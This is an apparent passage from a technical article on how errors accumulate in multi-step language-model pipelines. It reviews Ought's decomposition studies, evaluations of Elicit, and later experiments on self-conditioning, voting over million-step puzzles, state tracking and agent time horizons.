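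A drop from 61% to 54% is about nine answers, which could be chance, especially as arms from the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. But pruning could plausibly lower accuracy, because it can discard relevant paragraphs that the generation step can't recover. On the experiments task, pruning doubled the share of selected paragraphs that were relevant, from 0.14 to 0.29, but reduced recall from 0.77 to 0.54. Ought had noticed that generation coped fairly well with irrelevant paragraphs, so it tuned its selection methods to keep too many paragraphs rather than too few.

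Adding worked examples to the generation prompt was Ought's most successful addition, and it did not lengthen the chain. Each example had a question, a supporting paragraph and an expert's answer. The examples showed the model what a good answer looked like, and that it should give figures where the paper had them. Adherence accuracy rose to 70%.

Compared with the original baseline, this version cut false negatives from 51 to 18 and eliminated the four invented answers. But false positives, where the program reported adherence information that wasn't there, rose from six to 12. In one, the program gave the number of children who entered a study and how long researchers followed them, which doesn't show whether they kept to the treatment. Answers padded with irrelevant information rose from one to six, and four answers now addressed the wrong question. These increases are roughly what one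 should expect when the selection stage lets more paragraphs through, since each extra paragraph is another chance to find something that resembles an answer.

### Placebos and parallel branches

In the placebo study, the program had to decide whether a trial used a placebo and, if so, describe it. The baseline classified 71% of 48 trials correctly. In all 14 errors, it missed a placebo, and the selection step had again failed to find the clearest passage.

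The baseline recognised the placebo in six of the 20 trials that had one, and described it correctly in five. It did not describe the placebos it had missed, so 14 of its 15 description errors came from the classification step.

Ought's replacement had two parallel branches. One identified the trial's arms, described each, asked whether any looked like a placebo, and then asked whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The other asked separately whether each paragraph indicated a placebo, then combined the answers. The program reported a placebo if either branch found one and the other didn't contradict it.

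Classification accuracy rose to 98% (47 of 48). Ought's researchers found from the traces that the paragraph branch was responsible for almost all of the improvement. Whenever the arms branch found a likely placebo, it also inferred that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and returned "unclear". The final step did not use this answer, so the fault wasted model calls but did no harm. The same fault would have corrupted the classification of every trial with a placebo if it had occurred in a step that everything else depended on. Without the traces, Ought might well have credited the improvement to the more elaborate branch.

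In the paragraph branch, a single paragraph judged to rule out a placebo overrode any number of paragraphs that indicated one, so one error could make the program miss a placebo. If a paper had 40 paragraphs and the model wrongly ruled out a placebo in 1% of them, independently, the program would miss about a third of all placebos. It missed at most one in 20, so the model must have made this mistake in much less than 1% of paragraphs.

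Description accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, a gain of eight correct descriptions out of 20. This was far fewer than the 14 failures that classification errors had caused in the baseline. At most one of the seven remaining failures could have come from classification, so most were new failures in finding or writing the description, as with the adherence oracle.

Ought also tried a keyword rule that used no language model. It answered no if the paper contained a term such as "open-label", yes if it contained a word such as "placebo", and no otherwise. On this yes-or-no question, the rule got 94% of classifications right, only two trials fewer than the full decomposition. It scored only 10% on descriptions, and Ought expected it to fail on topics like adherence, which papers discuss in many different words.

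A step that helps on one task may not help on another. When Ought replaced the old ranking model on this task with the selection method from the adherence study, classification accuracy fell from 71% to 65%, and the number of correct descriptions fell from five to two.

### Testing the design on other questions

Ought developed these methods on medical trials, then tested them on 100 questions from Qasper, a public set of questions that specialists had asked and answered about papers on language processing. The baseline got 38% right, the new selection stage 55%, and that stage with worked examples 69%. Pruning, which got 53%, again brought no benefit.

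The methods ranked in the same order as they had for adherence, which is reasonable evidence that the design transfers. This also reduces the worry that Ought had compared seven versions on the same adherence test set, since the best version in such a comparison is likely to look a little better than it is. But the worked examples in the Qasper prompts came from Qasper, so moving to a new field still required some correct answers from that field.

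The workflow depends on having correct answers. Two paid workers each answered every medical question, and an Ought employee decided on the final version, often making substantial changes. Ought also corrected mistakes in these answers when it noticed them during evaluation. This is sensible but may favour the programs, because people are more likely to recheck an answer when a program disagrees with it. Where nobody knows the right answer, a developer can still read the traces but has no list of failures to start from.

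The studies' results also depend on the model they used, text-davinci-002. It could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its own reply, so most papers did not fit in a prompt. Ought acknowledged that its decompositions mostly helped the model use long texts. A current model can read the whole paper in one call, which removes much of the selection problem.

The case studies are limited as evidence on compounding mainly because their chains were short. A program might make hundreds of calls, but most of them ran in parallel, and an answer usually depended on only a few calls in sequence. Ought compared different designs but did not measure how accuracy changed as a chain of similar steps got longer.

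### Elicit after Ought

Ought mostly stopped work soon afterwards. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It sold Elicit its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept a share of the company. Its board expected Ought's operations to be "minimal for the next few years" and said Ought might resume activities if Elicit made money.

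ICE did not become a finished product. Its PyPI page, *Interactive Composition Explorer*, still describes it as an early version whose interface may change at any time. In May 2025, the software index ecosyste.ms dated ICE's latest code change to April 2025.

Elicit had over 200,000 monthly users at the time of the split and raised $9 million. It announced another $22 million in February 2025. Its main product for medical research now carries out systematic reviews, in which researchers search for every study on a question, screen out the irrelevant ones and extract data from the rest. In May 2026, Elicit still attributed the product's design to Ought's ideas about process supervision.

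Outside researchers have tested Elicit several times, and the results depend heavily on the date of the test. The worst are in *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* (Meliante, Coco and colleagues, 2025), which tried to reproduce four published reviews on glaucoma. Elicit found 26 of the 106 studies in those reviews. When the researchers uploaded the papers themselves, 51% of the extracted data was accurate, 12.5% was wrong, and the rest was missing or imprecise. But they date their research to February 2023, so they probably tested something close to the system Ought was trying to fix.

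Elicit did much better in tests from the summer of 2024. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) checked 90 extractions from 30 articles and found precision and recall of 92%. Elicit had no failures on study design or population, but recall was only 77% on the items specific to each review, such as the main outcome. Four extractions contained made-up, mislabelled or otherwise incorrect values.

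The same researchers gave each article to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in an ordinary chat with the whole PDF attached. ChatGPT's precision was 91% and its recall 89%, neither significantly different from Elicit's. Ninety extractions are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition, since the two products differ in many ways. The result is consistent with Ought's concern in *Iterated Decomposition* that chains of legible steps would need better tools to stay competitive as models improved.

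Elicit left information out more often than it got information wrong. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20 randomised trials and judged only 4.3% of its extractions to be wrong or different from the human reviewers'. Another 45.7% were partly right but missed something important. Nineteen of the 20 extractions of treatment effects, usually the information readers most want, were incomplete.

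Small error rates also add up across the fields of a single study. The sports-nutrition review *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* (2026) used Elicit in late 2025 to draft its data tables. People then checked the tables and disagreed with Elicit on about 0.9% of fields, but three of the 15 studies had at least one disagreement. If each of the three had only one, there were about 22 fields per study, and the product rule would predict errors in 18% of studies. That is close to the observed 20%, though three studies are too few to test the rule.

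The most recent figures cover the stages of a review separately. In November 2026, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues compared Elicit with published reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. They work for Pfizer and Elicit, so the evaluation is not independent. Search found 95.0% of the relevant studies, abstract screening kept 96.9% of the relevant ones, full-paper screening kept 99.5%, and 95.6% of extractions were accurate.

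Tang and colleagues tested each stage on its own set of reviews and gave no figure for the whole process. If errors were independent across stages, about 92% of relevant studies would reach extraction, and about 88% of the data that belongs in the final review would be present and correct. The true figures could be higher if studies that are easy to find are also easy to screen, or if users combine keyword searches with the search by meaning that Tang and colleagues tested, as Elicit now recommends. They could be lower if users write vaguer screening criteria than Cochrane's reviewers do, because every later stage depends on those criteria.

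## Later experiments on chains of hundreds of steps or more

Measuring how errors build up along a chain requires a task that can get longer without getting harder. Sinha and colleagues made one from a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Because the dictionary is in the prompt and each turn supplies the next word, the model needs no outside knowledge and no plan, so any failure is a failure of execution.

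They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters were nearly the same on single turns.

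Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. A product rule based on the first few turns would therefore have been too optimistic.

### Self-conditioning

Longer runs have longer contexts, and models often do worse with long contexts whatever they contain. To separate this effect from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when the history had no errors, and that decline must come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect, in which a model makes more errors when its context contains its own errors, self-conditioning.

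Increasing model size solved only one of the two problems. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. A plausible reason is that models learn to continue a text's existing pattern, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

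Earlier mistakes no longer lowered accuracy when Qwen3 models used their reasoning mode. At turn 100, the models were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when all of them were right. Training that rewards correct answers may make models less likely to continue a pattern. The program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which left less to imitate. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, because the checks filled up the context and contained arithmetic errors. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context helped a lot.

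Dropping old turns works here because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs. It also makes the task more like Ought's recipes, in which each call receives only its own question and the answers passed to it. Such a call can still be given a false subanswer, but the model has no long record of mistakes to imitate, as it would in one growing context.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent runs on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures could be too high, because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may just be unable to do that step.

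Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one call. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one call. With it, and with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. By the product rule, GPT-5's result requires an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps.

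### The shape of the decline

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, looked at how accuracy falls with length when a model does a long task within a single call. They used about 200,000 prompts, three reasoning models and eight tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. The product rule, they report, does not fit the results well. Their alternative concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens. Small errors in attention add up over the text, and the output goes wrong only when their sum crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, accuracy is

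a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the lower incomplete gamma function. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly compete with the right one. Raju and Netrapalli fitted both to each combination of model and task.

When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with the product rule, both set to give 50% at length 100.

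| Length | Product rule | Two-parameter formula, q = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

If accuracy really follows this curve, a chain of short calls could be far more reliable than one long call, assuming that handing work from one call to the next adds no errors. Under the product rule, splitting a 100-step task into four calls of 25 steps doesn't change the success rate, because 0.84^4 is still about 0.5. Under this curve, all four calls succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

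The curve is better supported than the explanation for it. A formula with two adjustable parameters fits data more easily than a rule with one. The published version assumes that attention errors are correlated, but a version in which they accumulate independently fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli chose the correlated version mainly because its values of q were easier to interpret. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula fitted once the prompt imposed one method.

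Agents on open-ended tasks depart from the product rule in another way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats independent compounding as a null model, a baseline to test results against and not an established law. It finds that runs tend to go either well or very badly. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. These collapses did not coincide with the context filling up.

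Self-conditioning could produce this pattern, since a run with no early errors would stay accurate while one with a few would get steadily worse. But Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse, and their finding is based on a handful of the papers they surveyed.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent errors from compounding at all. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The program made separate calls for each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.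 The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that did not use extended reasoning.

For each move, the program sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it reaches a lead of k votes first with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99.9% step accuracy, requiring a lead of two gives about a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

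The full run contained no errors. Each move took at least three calls, for a minimum of 3.1 million, and settling close votes took relatively few more. One move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The errors mostly varied from one sample to the next, as voting requires. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. The program also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

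Voting barely helped in the running-total task. All the votes came from calls that saw the same error-filled history, which may have biased them towards the same mistake.

Small steps also keep voting affordable, because separate calls rarely produce exactly the same long answer. Under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a million-step task with 99% accuracy per step costs more than 10,000 times as much when each call covers 1,000 steps as when it covers one.

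Unlike Ought's tasks, the puzzle had a known division into steps, a short list of disks that described the whole position, and one right answer for each step, which let the program count votes by exact match. Because the answers were known, the experimenters could also measure step accuracy on a sample of moves and choose the model and the voting margin before paying for the full run. For Ought's film reviews, somebody had to invent the subclaims, and two good answers about a clinical trial can be worded quite differently. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They showed that cheap, unreliable calls can carry out a very long plan without error after a person has divided the task into steps.

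### Steps that voting cannot fix

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces swap ends along a row with one empty cell. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, only 195 when n is 13, and the prompt again contained the strategy. Isolated calls generally did better than one long answer. Most moves almost never went wrong, but a few went wrong more than half the time. On these, OpenAI's o4-mini usually left out a piece while copying a long row of identical pieces.

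Extra votes don't help with these moves. Later calls can't correct them either, because each one starts from the position it receives without checking it. Similarly, Ought's generation step could not recover a paragraph lost to pruning.

GPT-5.2's success depended mostly on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model usually got wrong, and little on the number of steps. With isolated calls and voting, it solved 20% of puzzles at n = 13, 100% at 14, none at 15, 96% at 16 and none at 17, whereas any rule based on length alone would predict a steady decline.

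LEAD, the proposed remedy, starts with several isolated calls and accepts the move if they all return the same one. Otherwise, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes votes from the rest until one answer leads by three. The extra context can greatly improve accuracy. At n = 15, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that move and every time when it started two moves earlier.

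| Method, with o4-mini | 143 moves | 168 moves | 195 moves | Tokens per 195-move attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One isolated call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 million |
| Isolated calls with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

LEAD still fails if all the isolated calls return the same wrong move. For GPT-5.2 at n = 17, this would have happened so often that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial votes from 17 to 70. The success rate reached 80%, but each attempt used about 44 million tokens, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting. Mixing models might use fewer tokens, since different moves were hard for different models, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test this.

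### Carrying exact numbers through 196 tool calls

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) went back to a single growing context. They had a model, gpt-oss-120b, run MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint called a digest. Ordinary software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls to them in the right order and carry four 32-bit numbers from each call to the next. One wrong bit ruins the digest, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. Because every tool call has a known correct input, the experimenters could find exactly where a run first went wrong, whereas Ought could only look for such points by reading traces.

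On the model's main hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a digest got it right. That is a 62% success rate, which by the product rule corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. But another 71 sessions, some of them abandoned development runs, produced no digest, and counting them lowers the success rate to 20%. On a second provider, only two of 73 sessions produced a digest, and both were wrong. The study shows that a fairly small model can do the task, but it gives no firm estimate of how often the model succeeds.

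Success depended on keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context. Without it, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Reasoning models did well in the running-total experiment even after the program deleted their old reasoning, but each answer in that task gives the one number that the next turn needs. The MD5 model has to keep its place in a 64-round procedure and reorder four numbers itself. Putting the same reasoning into the model's visible messages didn't help, so the format it learned in training probably matters too.

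In a harder version, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with more calls to the same model and took a majority vote of three for each operation, for a total of nearly 600 calls per digest. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic errors but did not help with mistakes in carrying numbers forward, which caused most of the failures. Correcting every arithmetic result did not rescue a run in which the main model had already made a mistake. These mistakes were not all random, since seven long runs jumped straight from round 39 to round 48.

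### Agents without an answer key

Most agent tasks have no exact record to compare a run against, so a person or a model has to judge where the run went wrong. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make this judgement in *AgentProcessBench*. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. After an error, they also marked every step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

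The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels. It correctly located the first error in only 65.8% of runs, a figure that includes runs where it correctly found no error. Fan and colleagues examined two models' mistakes in detail and found that both tended to call steps correct, much as Ought's film-review judges had. A program that relied on such a model to find the first error and restart the chain from there would often restart in the wrong place.

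Imperfect judgements of steps can still help a program choose between finished runs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode picked the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions, its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2% if it considered the steps as well as the outcome. These percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the gain is four more correct answers.

The best-known measure of current agents is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need rather than by the number of steps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, and that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder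 set of tasks with checkable answers.

The hours a task takes a person don't determine how many steps an agent needs. A person making one move per second would need 12 days for the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, while an agent that can write code needs only a short program. Two agents may also take very different numbers of steps to fix the same bug. If a 27-hour task took 1,000 steps and every step had to be right, a 50% success rate would imply 99.93% accuracy per step. With 10,000 steps, it would imply 99.993%. Neither figure would be a good estimate of step accuracy for a coding agent that runs tests and fixes many of its own mistakes.

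The time horizons are uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people take. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not check this without more of METR's data.
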